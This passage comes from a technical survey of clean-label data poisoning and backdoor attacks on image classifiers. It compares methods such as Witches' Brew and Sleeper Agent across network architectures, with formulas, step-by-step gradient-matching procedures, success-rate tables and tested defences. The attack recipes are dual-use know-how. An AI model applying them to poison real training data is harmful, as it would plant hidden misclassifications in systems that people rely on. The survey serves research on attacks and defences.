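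The surrogates' loss was a poor guide to the attack's success. In a test with 10% of the training set poisoned, the loss fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then stayed flat. A surrogate misclassifies the target only when the loss is negative, so two steps were never enough, on average, to cause this. But the poisons' small effects add up over the victim's whole training, and success on newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200 rounds.

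The attacker also does not need to control exactly which poisons the victim collects. Huang and colleagues designed 5,000 poisons together and gave the victim a random 500 of them, and the attack worked better than with 500 poisons designed on their own.

The perturbation bound was 8/255, but the attack could also shift the colours of the whole picture slightly, so the total change could exceed that bound. In one example that Zheng and Li show, this shift turned a dog green.

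### Transfer between three small networks

Huang and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10, using victim models trained from scratch without data augmentation. The poisons were dog pictures that made up 1% of the training set (10% of the dog class), and the goal was to get a particular bird classified as a dog. The three architectures were ResNet20, VGG13 and ConvNetBN. ConvNetBN is a six-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch of pictures. The table shows success rates in percent.

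| Surrogate | Victim: ConvNetBN | Victim: ResNet20 | Victim: VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 90 | 48 | 87 |
| ResNet20 | 72 | 72 | 85 |
| VGG13 | 56 | 26 | 49 |

Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded 85% of the time on VGG13, but those made on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time on ResNet20. Transfer in one direction therefore does not predict transfer in the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that VGG13 may be a poor surrogate because it lacks batch normalisation, and that batch normalisation might keep poisons from becoming too specific to one network. Repeating the experiment on a VGG13 with batch normalisation would test this explanation.

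The table also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of matching the victim's architecture. Poisons succeeded 70% of the time on average in the three tests where the surrogate and victim shared an architecture, and 62% in the six where they didn't. Within each group, every network is used equally often as surrogate and as victim, so general differences in surrogate strength and victim vulnerability should largely cancel out. The choice of surrogate mattered more than matching architectures. Averaged over the victims, poisons made on ConvNetBN or ResNet20 succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with 44% for those made on VGG13. Even against a VGG13 victim, the other two surrogates worked much better than VGG13 itself.

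Every victim in the table was trained from scratch, so new weights alone cannot explain the differences. The numbers are still noisy, since ConvNetBN poisons succeeded on ConvNetBN 90% of the time in this table and 95% in a separate test of the victim's training settings. Success also depended heavily on the individual target picture, more than on the pair of classes.

In that separate test, changing the victim's step size or batch size gave success rates between 83% and 98%. Standard augmentation, with random crops and flips, lowered the rate from 95% to 76%. Changing the architecture from ConvNetBN to ResNet20 lowered it more than any of these changes, while changing to VGG13 lowered it almost not at all.

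Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 with this attack took about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues calculate that the attack needs as much computation as almost 8,900 passes of ordinary training, and estimate that poisoning ImageNet for a ResNet-18 this way would take more than 500 GPU-days.

### Witches' Brew: matching the direction of the gradient

The simplest way to get a bird classified as a dog would be to add the bird's picture to the training set with the label "dog". Training on it would push the weights directly towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can perturb correctly labelled dogs so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. *Witches' Brew* by Geiping and colleagues turns this into a formula. Let

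$$g_t=\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_t;\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

be the gradient from the falsely labelled target and the summed gradient from the $P$ poisons. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal B(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert},$$

which is 1 minus the alignment of the two gradients.

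Suppose a surrogate has only two weights, with a target gradient of (3, 4) and a poison gradient of (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the alignment is

$$\frac{3\times4+4\times3}{5\times5}=0.96.$$

If training takes a step of size 0.01 against the poison's gradient, the loss on the falsely labelled target falls by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. Suppose the victim model has the same target gradient, (3, 4), but its poison gradient is (4, −3). The products 12 and −12 cancel, so the alignment is 0, and training on the poison leaves the target's loss unchanged to first order.

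The two networks in this example have the same number of weights only for simplicity. A ResNet's gradient and a VGG's gradient usually have different numbers of entries, so the attacker cannot take the cosine between them. For the attack to transfer, the poisons' gradient must align with the gradient it imitates when both are computed in the victim's network, as it did in the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues instead compared the surrogate's pixel gradients with the victim's.

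The attack itself has four steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose training pictures from the class the attacker wants the victim to predict, and give them random perturbations within ε.
3. Randomly shift, crop and flip the pictures, compute $\mathcal B$, adjust the pixels to lower it and clip any change larger than ε. Do this 250 times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

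The attack is calculated from only the poisons and one set of trained weights, so it does not need the rest of the training set. It uses the gradients of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the last layer of features. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours with a public pretrained network as the surrogate.

Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients, because gradients change greatly in size during training. Minimising the squared distance between the gradients, which matches their size as well, lowered the success rate on a ResNet-18 from 91.25% to 61.25%. Squared distance worked better in very narrow versions of the same network, however, so the best objective depends on the architecture.

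### The proposition and its strongest assumption

Geiping and colleagues also prove a result about when ordinary training on poisoned data will lower the attacker's loss. Write $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on the falsely labelled target and $L_{\text{train}}$ for the training loss, and let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between their gradients at step $k$. If $C$ limits how quickly the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change, a training step of size $\alpha_k$ gives

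$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k)-\alpha_k\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}\rVert\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\,C\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the progress from aligned gradients, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha_k\,C<\cos\gamma_k\;\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

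(The fraction is inverted in the published proposition but correct in its proof.) With better alignment, the victim can take larger steps that still help the attacker. At zero or negative alignment, no step size satisfies the condition.

The second part of the proposition concerns the whole training run. If the alignment stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, and the training steps do not become too small first, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero. Small weight changes then no longer affect the target's loss to first order. The victim may still classify the target correctly at that point, so the result makes the attack plausible but does not guarantee success.

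Geiping and colleagues identify their strongest assumption as the gradients staying aligned at nearly all the weights the victim passes through during training. The attacker maximises alignment at only one set of weights, taken from a clean surrogate model that has finished training. A victim with a different architecture never reaches the surrogate's weights.

The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, and clean pictures contribute most of that gradient. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and each batch has 128 pictures, a batch contains 1.28 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. The poisons have to outweigh the clean pictures often enough to keep the average alignment positive.

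To check this assumption, Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data, and recorded the alignment throughout. The alignment was positive for both networks early in training. It later became negative for the clean network, where normal training works against the false label, but stayed positive for the poisoned one. This supports the assumption when the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate. They did not repeat the measurement on a different architecture, which would have shown directly whether failed transfer comes from lost alignment.

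There is also a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could turn the poison into a copy of the target labelled "dog", and the two gradients would be identical for any weights and any architecture. A small ε prevents this and restricts the attacker to changes that may work only in certain networks. If so, a larger ε should especially help transfer between architectures, although Geiping and colleagues did not test this separately.

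### When the victim augments its data

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, random cropping and flipping had made the label-consistent backdoor almost completely ineffective. Geiping and colleagues tested whether such augmentation also weakens gradient matching. They used a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255. They made poisons for ten random combinations of classes and target, and trained eight victims on each set.

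When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, the attack succeeded every time. When only the victim augmented its pictures, the success rate fell to 32.5%. When the attacker also applied random shifts, crops and flips while designing the poisons, the rate rose to 91.25%. The attack differentiates through these operations, so it can find pixel changes that keep working after a picture is shifted or flipped.

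The 32.5% and 91.25% results have large standard errors, 12 and 6 percentage points respectively, but the difference between them is clear. The surrogate and victim had the same architecture, so architecture does not explain the difference.

An ensemble of eight surrogates, without augmentation by the attacker, had a 78.75% success rate. Geiping and colleagues say that augmentation can replace such an ensemble, which makes sense only if the victim also augmented its data in that test. Their table lists the victim as not augmenting, but then the ensemble would have lowered success from 100% to 78.75%, so the entry may be a mistake.

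In the same framework, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope's objective and 1.25% for feature collision. MetaPoison was tuned for a smaller ε with added colour shifts, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On a six-layer convolutional network with ε = 32/255, Bullseye Polytope's objective reached 78.75% and feature collision 52.5%. Feature-based attacks can therefore work on a network trained from scratch, at least if it is shallow and the perturbation is large.

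### The benchmark and the mixed ensemble

Geiping and colleagues also ran their attack in Schwarzschild and colleagues' training-from-scratch test, which uses a tighter ε of 8/255. All earlier attacks had success rates between 0% and 4% in that test. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
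| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s, two VGG11s | 49 | 38 | 35 |

Here the attack succeeds often enough on the surrogate's own architecture that a loss of transfer can be seen. With one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, success fell by 9 percentage points on MobileNetV2 and by 37 on VGG11. With 100 trials, chance could explain the 9-point drop but not the 37-point drop. VGG11 lacks the residual connections that ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 both have.

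In the other rows, adding VGG11s to the ensemble raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, close to the 38% on MobileNetV2. Most of the original loss therefore came from the mismatch between surrogate and victim, rather than from VGG11 being hard to poison. Adding more ResNet-18s did not help on VGG11, so the improvement came from the variety of architectures, not the number of surrogates. Adding MobileNetV2s barely changed the result on MobileNetV2, so the smaller gap there may reflect a slightly harder victim.

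But the mixed ensemble contained all three victim architectures. Its 35% success rate on VGG11 shows that one set of poisons can work on several architectures that the attacker has anticipated. It does not show transfer to an unknown architecture, although Geiping and colleagues describe the result as generalising across architectures. To test that, they would have had to leave VGG11 out of the ensemble and then attack it.

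The 8% also seems hard to reconcile with MetaPoison, whose ResNet20 poisons succeeded 85% of the time on VGG13. Both tests used poisons made on a ResNet to attack a VGG trained from scratch, but most other conditions differed. The MetaPoison victims were trained without data augmentation, the poisons had extra colour shifts, and the goal was always to have a bird classified as a dog, whereas the benchmark drew its classes at random. MetaPoison also used partly trained surrogates, which may have produced less specialised poisons than the benchmark's fully trained ResNet-18 did. None of the experiments varied these factors one at a time across the two architectures, so the 8% does not establish that VGGs generally resist poisons made on ResNets.

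### A related attack with high transfer rates

Zheng and Li arrived at a similar method by a different route. They first compute the weight change the attacker wants, $\delta_\theta=-\alpha g_t$. They then compare the poisons' pixel gradients before and after that change and adjust the pixels along

$$-\Big(\nabla_{x}L(x;\theta+\delta_\theta)-\nabla_{x}L(x;\theta)\Big)\;\approx\;\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\,g_t.$$

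The right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the gradient of $\langle g_t,g_p\rangle$ with respect to the pixels. Their attack thus increases the numerator of the alignment fraction without dividing by the gradients' lengths. It needs only first derivatives and took roughly half as long as MetaPoison on VGG-13 and ResNet-20.

They attacked the same three kinds of network as Huang and colleagues, using eight surrogates of one architecture at a time. The attack succeeded in 88 of 90 runs when surrogate and victim had the same architecture. When the architectures differed, the success rate averaged 80% for poisons made on ConvNetBN, 75% for VGG-13 and 88% for ResNet-20. It was at least 70% for every pair of architectures.

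These rates are much higher than those in the benchmark, but Zheng and Li made the attack easier by blending a copy of the target, at 10% opacity, into every poison before perturbing it. The blending alone can change a pixel by up to 25 out of 255, and it gives every network the same visible trace of the target. They also used only three target pictures, with ten runs for each combination of target, surrogate and victim.

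One of their tests omitted the blended target. They made poisons on ConvNetBN with ε = 16/255 and tried to get an airplane misclassified as any other class. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 30 runs, which were spread evenly over all three architectures. The blend is therefore not essential for transfer between these networks, though causing any misclassification is easier than causing a particular one.

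### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-18 with 80% success by altering 0.05% of the training images within a bound of ε = 8/255. The surrogate was also a ResNet-18, so this is a same-architecture result. The attack is larger than that percentage suggests, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 0.05% of the training set is about half the images in the chosen class.

For the transfer tests, Geiping and colleagues raised the budget to 0.1% and ε to 16/255. They made poisons on several common networks, without using the victim's architecture in the design, and trained other networks on them from scratch. In some cases the poisons caused the intended misclassification on these other networks. But each rate is an average of only ten runs. Five successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so ten runs are enough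 to show that transfer is possible but too few to rank the architectures reliably.

The attack seems to tolerate differences in the data fairly well. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, including poisons, the attack succeeded in all five runs. When the surrogate was also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five. With 70% of the data removed, it succeeded in three of five runs, whether or not the surrogate's data was also reduced. All the data came from ImageNet, so these tests do not cover an attacker who must use images from another source.

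### Google's Cloud AutoML

Both teams also attacked Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trained image classifiers on data its customers uploaded. The service hid the architecture and training procedure, so the attackers could not choose a matching surrogate.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisons they had made on ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned (5% of the dog class), more than 15% of the models classified the target as a dog. With only 20 models, this rate reflects just a few successes.

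Geiping and colleagues tried a single case on ImageNet, aiming to have a photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador retriever. They made the poisons on a ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.1% of the training set, or about one class's worth of images, and raised ε to 32/255, four times the bound in the benchmark. They then had the service train five models on the poisoned data. All five ranked "Labrador retriever" among their top five predictions, but only one ranked it first.

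The success rate is 20% by the usual definition, which counts only the top prediction, but with five runs the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The repeated appearance in the top five suggests that the poisons influenced the models, but usually too weakly to change the top prediction.

The two tests are closer to a real attack than any of the laboratory comparisons, but that realism means they provide little evidence about the effect of architecture in particular. The service may have differed from the surrogates in its augmentation, its optimiser and whether it started from pretrained weights, and any of these could have weakened the poisons.

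### More than one target

The gradient-matching attacks described so far aim to change the model's answer for only one picture. With more targets, the same poisons have to imitate several gradients at once. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, their success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 4% poisoned, it was still only 18% for 16 targets. Later work, such as *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024), broadens the target from a single picture to an object whose appearance can vary.

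Geiping and colleagues chose their target images at random, and they think the images had too little in common for the same poisons to work on several at once. In a backdoor attack, the images to be misclassified all share a trigger, so their gradients may be easier to imitate together.

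## Sleeper Agent and the test against an unknown architecture, 2021

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient matching to backdoors. Two of the team, Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein, had also worked on the 2020 survey that listed architecture-agnostic clean-label backdoors as an open problem. The attack makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of birds so that the victim model labels any picture of a dog with a certain patch as "bird". As in the hidden-trigger attack, the training pictures never contain the patch, which the attacker adds at test time.

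A targeted poison imitates the gradient of one mislabelled picture. A backdoor also has to work on dogs that the attacker has never seen, so Souri and colleagues paste the patch $p$ onto $K$ dogs from the training set and average their gradients:

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_j+p;\theta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

The attack then adjusts the poisons, as in *Witches' Brew*, until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as $g_{\text{adv}}$.

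A simple calculation shows why the average should carry over to new dogs. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that all the patched dogs share and a part specific to one picture. If the specific parts are unrelated and about equally long, the average of 100 of them is about a tenth as long as each one, while the shared part is unchanged. The poisons then mostly match the shared part, which new dogs with the patch should have too. Some of that part would push the model to label every dog "bird", with or without the patch, but the thousands of clean dogs in the training set work against this.

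### Choosing the pictures and retraining the surrogate

This basic version succeeded on only about a third of patched test pictures. Souri and colleagues added two steps to improve it.

The first is to choose which bird images to poison, by picking those with the largest training gradients on the surrogate. These tend to be images that are hard for the surrogate to classify. They change the weights much more than easily recognised images do, and the attacker can redirect that change.

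The second step is to retrain the surrogate while designing the poisons. *Witches' Brew* kept the surrogate's weights fixed after clean training, but the victim trains on poisoned data, which affects its weights. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the current poisons every 50 steps during the 250-step optimisation, four times in total, and continue with the new weights each time.

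The table shows success rates in percent for a ResNet-18 victim with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10's training set (10% of the target class) with ε = 16/255.

| | Random birds | Birds with the longest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 33.95 | 63.49 |
| Four rounds of retraining | 59.42 | 85.27 |

Each step adds between 22 and 30 percentage points with or without the other, so the two seem to fix largely separate problems. All four versions also vary the position of the patch while designing the poisons. With the patch fixed in one corner and neither extra step, the success rate was 19.25%. Two rounds of retraining gave 70.66% and eight rounds gave 86.48%, only slightly more than four rounds did.

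Souri and colleagues also measured how closely the poisons' gradient aligned with the gradient it was designed to match during the victim's training. Alignment was much higher with both extra steps than with neither. That supports the theory behind gradient matching, but the victim was again a ResNet-18, so the measurement does not show whether alignment drops sharply in a different architecture.

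The attack succeeds much more often with more poisons and a larger perturbation bound. With ε = 16/255, the ResNet-18 victim mislabelled 24.71% of patched pictures after training on 50 poisons, 49.76% after 100 and 72.48% after 250. With 500 poisons, lowering ε to 8/255 reduced the success rate from 85.27% to 37.32%. The patch covers 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture.

Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with the two older clean-label backdoors, poisoning 1% of the training set with ε = 16/255. On three architectures trained from scratch, the label-consistent and hidden-trigger attacks scored between 2.78% and 5.02%, while Sleeper Agent scored between 75.96% and 86.60%. Sleeper Agent was the first hidden-trigger backdoor to work well enough on victims trained from scratch for a transfer test to be meaningful.

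### Transfer to other architectures

The next table gives success rates in percent on CIFAR-10, with the same budget and ε. Every victim model was trained from scratch, so the first row already includes the effect of new weights. The attacker had the victim's training set in every case.

| Surrogates | Retraining rounds | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNetV2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
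| One model of the victim's architecture | 4 | 85.27 | 72.92 | 75.15 |
| One ResNet-18 | 4 | – | 29.10 | 31.96 |
| One VGG11 | Not stated | 57.47 | – | – |
| Two MobileNetV2s and two ResNet-34s | 0 | 70.30 | – | 46.48 |
| Four models, victim's architecture left out | 0 | 63.11 | 42.40 | 55.28 |
| Six models, victim's architecture included | 0 | 68.46 | 67.28 | 85.37 |

(The published table also prints averages, but three of the four do not match the figures beside them. The two rates for a single ResNet-18, for example, average 30.53%, and the table prints 29.86%.)

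Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 85% of the time on another ResNet-18 and 29% of the time on a MobileNetV2. About 12 points of that 56-point drop occur because MobileNetV2 is harder to poison, since even poisons made on a MobileNetV2 succeeded only 73% of the time there. The other 44 points come from the mismatch between the two architectures. For VGG11, the loss from the mismatch, calculated the same way, is 43 points. Because the attack works on all three architectures when the surrogate matches the victim, these results are much firmer evidence for the survey's open problem than anything available when it was published.

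Transfer from VGG11 to ResNet-18 was considerably better, at 57.47%. Souri and colleagues ran this test to imitate an attacker whose surrogate is weaker than the victim's model. The VGG11 poisons were about two thirds as effective on ResNet-18 as poisons made with a matching surrogate, while the ResNet-18 poisons were a little over two fifths as effective on VGG11. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite with MetaPoison, so it is hard to say that either family is generally the better surrogate.

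The ensemble rows contain the test that was missing from *Witches' Brew*, whose mixed ensemble included every victim's architecture. With the victim's architecture left out, the success rate was still 42% to 63%. Adding it raised the rate by 25 points on MobileNetV2 and 30 on VGG11, but only 5 on ResNet-18. Some of this gain may come from the ensemble's size, which grew from four models to six. (Going from two ResNet-18s to four, without retraining, raised success on another ResNet-18 from 64.70% to 74.81%.)

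On a ResNet-18 victim, the ensemble without a ResNet-18 did about as well as a single ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining (63.11% against 63.49%). Variety among the surrogates can make up for not knowing the architecture, at least for this victim. The ensemble with ResNet-34s reached 70.30%, but it is a weaker test because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of the same design.

The table leaves unclear how much an ensemble improves on one surrogate, because the single ResNet-18 was retrained four times and the ensembles were not retrained. Retraining added 22 points when the architectures matched, so ensembles with retraining might transfer better. But retraining could also fit the poisons more closely to one architecture's response to them, which would have made the single ResNet-18's poisons less effective on other networks. Testing poisons made with one ResNet-18 and no retraining against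 MobileNetV2 and VGG11 would distinguish these possibilities, but the study does not report that test.

### How much the class pair matters

Souri and colleagues drew the source and target classes at random, and success varied widely between pairs. They suggest that some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even when the patch is present. In one 24-run experiment, success averaged 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. If the transfer results are equally noisy, two averages need to differ by roughly 16 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

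The 43- and 44-point losses easily pass that test, as do the gains on MobileNetV2 and VGG11 from adding the victim's architecture. Several smaller differences do not. Replacing ResNet-18s with ResNet-34s in an ensemble with MobileNetV2s lowered the result on VGG11 from 55% to 46%, although the two ensembles are nearly the same. In the comparison with older attacks, the matching-surrogate rate was 86.60% instead of 75.15% for VGG11 and 78.84% instead of 85.27% for ResNet-18, which put VGG11 above ResNet-18 rather than below it.

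In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used the same gradient-matching objective with real sunglasses as the trigger, and fine-tuned a face-recognition ResNet-50 on photographs of ten people. With 10% of the target person's pictures poisoned and ε = 8/255, the success rates for five pairs of people were 0%, 22%, 49%, 51% and 98%. They think the 98% pair stood out because some of the target person's own photographs showed similar glasses. At ε = 16/255, the success rate was above 97% for all five pairs.

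The surrogate and victim had the same architecture in all those runs. A study that tested one architecture on the easy pair and another on the hard pair could therefore find a gap of nearly 100 points that architecture did not cause. A larger ε makes that mistake less likely, but it also makes the attack easier than it would be at the ε a cautious attacker would choose.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues altered about 500 images, or roughly 0.05% of the training set, with ε = 16/255 and a patch covering 1.79% of the image. The success rate was 44% on a ResNet-18 and 41% on a MobileNetV2. These results show that the attack scales to a large dataset, but they do not test transfer to another architecture, because each surrogate had the same architecture as the network it was used to attack.

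Retraining mattered here too, as two rounds doubled the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 22%. Lowering ε to 8/255 gave 28%, and halving the number of poisons gave 27%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a clean model would almost never choose the target class by accident, so even the lowest of these rates is a real effect. However, the 500 poisons make up close to 40% of the target class.

### Defences

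Souri and colleagues tested a range of defences on CIFAR-10, always with a ResNet-18 victim. The table shows the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean pictures, both in percent.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.27 | 92.31 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two pictures | 69.75 | 91.32 |
| STRIP | Blends test pictures with others and rejects those whose predictions stay too certain | 62.68 | 92.23 |
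| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 rounds | Makes the model unlearn suspected poisons | 59.51 | 64.55 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | Trains on perturbed pictures | 52.83 | 88.63 |
| Spectral signatures | Removes training pictures with statistically unusual features | 37.17 | 89.94 |
| Neuron pruning, threshold 0.10 | Switches off suspicious neurons | 27.87 | 71.75 |
| Activation clustering | Groups training pictures by their features and removes odd groups | 15.17 | 72.38 |
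| Differentially private training | Limits the influence of any one picture and adds noise | 13.14 | 70.00 |

The defences that stopped most attacks also lowered accuracy. Differentially private training lowered it by 22 points, which few companies would accept for a photo classifier. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that makes a model assign many pictures to one class, did not flag the target class in any trial.

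Spectral signatures offered the best compromise, with an attack success rate of 37%, and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. A victim who trained a VGG11 while the attacker designed the poisons on a ResNet-18 would do about as well, with an attack success rate of 32% and an accuracy of about 89%. But that protection depends on the attacker guessing the wrong architecture. If the attacker used the mixed ensemble that included VGG11s, the same victim would mislabel 85% of the patched pictures.

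### Replications and changes in training

The replication in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) used the official Sleeper Agent code with default settings to make 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The surrogate and victim were both ResNet32s, a small type of residual network that Souri and colleagues had not tested. With the original training settings, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time. The variation was even greater than in the original study, with a spread of 38.3 points. (The paper labels this a standard error, but 24 percentages cannot have one that large, so it must be the standard deviation.)

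The defence team then used its own settings to train a ResNet32 on the same poisoned datasets. Attack success fell to 4.5%, compared with 3.0% for a model trained after removing every poison. The network still classified about 90% of clean pictures correctly, so poor training does not explain the attack's failure. The team attributes the drop to the training hyperparameters, such as the step size and its schedule, but did not vary them one at a time.

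That loss of 45 points, with no change of architecture, is as large as the losses when the attack was transferred from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Souri and colleagues changed little in the training recipe between their transfer tests except the initial step size, so a real attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the recipe could do much worse than the results in their table.

*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made Sleeper Agent poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained other ResNet-18s on them in different ways. The success rate was 91.8% with ordinary SGD, 92.3% with Adam and 97.8% when the victim masked out random squares of its training pictures. It fell to 69.7% with mixup and 79.9% with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. None of these changes reduced the success rate nearly as much as those in the replication, and no study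 has yet identified which settings caused the drop there.

In the same series of tests, changing the architecture lowered success to 30.2% on MobileNetV2 and 31.9% on VGG11, almost exactly as in the original study. He and colleagues report 85.8% for Sleeper Agent on VGG11 in another table, although they state that all the poisons were made with ResNet-18s. That rate is typical when the surrogate and victim share an architecture, so they probably made those poisons with a VGG11.

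Their own method is meant to make poisons less dependent on one set of weights. At each stage, it shifts the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, and computes the gradient to imitate there. This raised Sleeper Agent's success by 5.3 points on ResNet-18, 7.4 on MobileNetV2 and 5.5 on VGG11. The search stays within the surrogate's architecture, which may explain why most of the gap between architectures remains.

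Some later comparisons report far lower success rates for Sleeper Agent, for reasons unrelated to transfer. *Checkerboard* reports 0.70% on CIFAR-10 with a matching ResNet-18 surrogate, but with only 20 poisons (0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class) and ε = 10/255. It reports 36.10% on a face dataset, also with 20 poisons, and 0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 520 poisons. The ImageNet result is harder to attribute to a small budget, because the poisons made up 40% of the target class and ε was 16/255. However, each test used only one pair of classes, and the choice of pair can determine whether the attack succeeds.

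Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that Sleeper Agent had success rates of 10.41% or less on six small datasets. They appear to have measured success on patched pictures from every class except the target, although Sleeper Agent is designed to work on only one source class. On a ten-class dataset, an attack that worked on 90% of patched dog pictures and on nothing else would score 10% by that measure.

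### Transformers

Souri et al. tested only small convolutional networks. He et al. extended the test to a pretrained vision transformer, on which poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 24.7% of the time. This is not far below the 30% on MobileNetV2, even though a transformer differs much more from a ResNet than MobileNetV2 does. But the transformer started from pretrained weights, while the attack assumes training from scratch, and He et al. did not test a transformer as the surrogate. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in success comes from the architecture mismatch and how much from the victim model itself. The sharpness-aware method of He et al. added only 1.6 points.

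In 2026, Dao, Doan and Wong published a more complete test in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. They used an improved version of Sleeper Agent that has a different loss for the triggered pictures and draws the surrogate's weights from many stages of training. The trigger was a real tennis ball next to a cat, and the goal was to make the victim's network classify the cat as a koala. The attacker poisoned 20% of the koala pictures with ε = 16/255, and the victims fine-tuned all the layers of pretrained networks. The table shows success rates in percent. DeiT-tiny is a small vision transformer.

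| Victim | Surrogate: ResNet-18 | Surrogate: MobileNetV2 | Surrogate: VGG11 | Surrogate: DeiT-tiny | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.4 | 86.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| VGG11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| DeiT-tiny | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 21.5 | 37.2 |

Transfer from a single surrogate nearly disappeared, even between convolutional networks where the original attack had kept about 30%. Fine-tuning probably accounts for part of this. If the attacker and the victim started from the same public weights, as seems likely, the poisons did not have to work from a new random initialization in the same-architecture tests. Every cross-architecture test changed both the architecture and the starting weights. Testing the poisons on a ResNet-18 pretrained separately from the surrogate would show how much of the drop from 81.5%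 comes from the weights alone. A tennis ball that varies in size, position and lighting is also a harder trigger than a fixed patch.

The transformer, DeiT-tiny, was the hardest victim even when the surrogate matched it, with an attack success rate of 21.5%, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the near-zero rates in its row. Poisons made on all four architectures together worked better on every victim than poisons made on the victim's own architecture, and they raised the rate on DeiT-tiny to 37.2%. Dao and colleagues did not test an ensemble that excluded the victim's architecture, so the leave-one-out results of 2021 still have no counterpart for transformers.

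## Image triggers that depend less on the surrogate, 2022 to 2026

An ensemble makes an attack less dependent on any one surrogate, but the attacker still has to guess which architectures to include. From 2022, several groups looked for clean-label backdoors that depend less on any surrogate. Some build the trigger from features that any good classifier of the target class should use. Others make the trigger without a classifier, or use a surrogate only to choose which images to alter.

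### Triggers that point into the target class

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, trace the weakness of earlier clean-label backdoors to their arbitrary triggers. A checkered square has nothing to do with birds, so the victim model has to learn the whole connection from the poisons. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a faint pattern, covering the whole picture, that makes birds look even more like birds to a surrogate:

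$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class pictures and $t$ is their label. Narcissus perturbs pictures to lower this loss, whereas the label-consistent attack raises it. The attacker adds the same $\delta$ to a few bird pictures and later, at three times the strength, to the test pictures.

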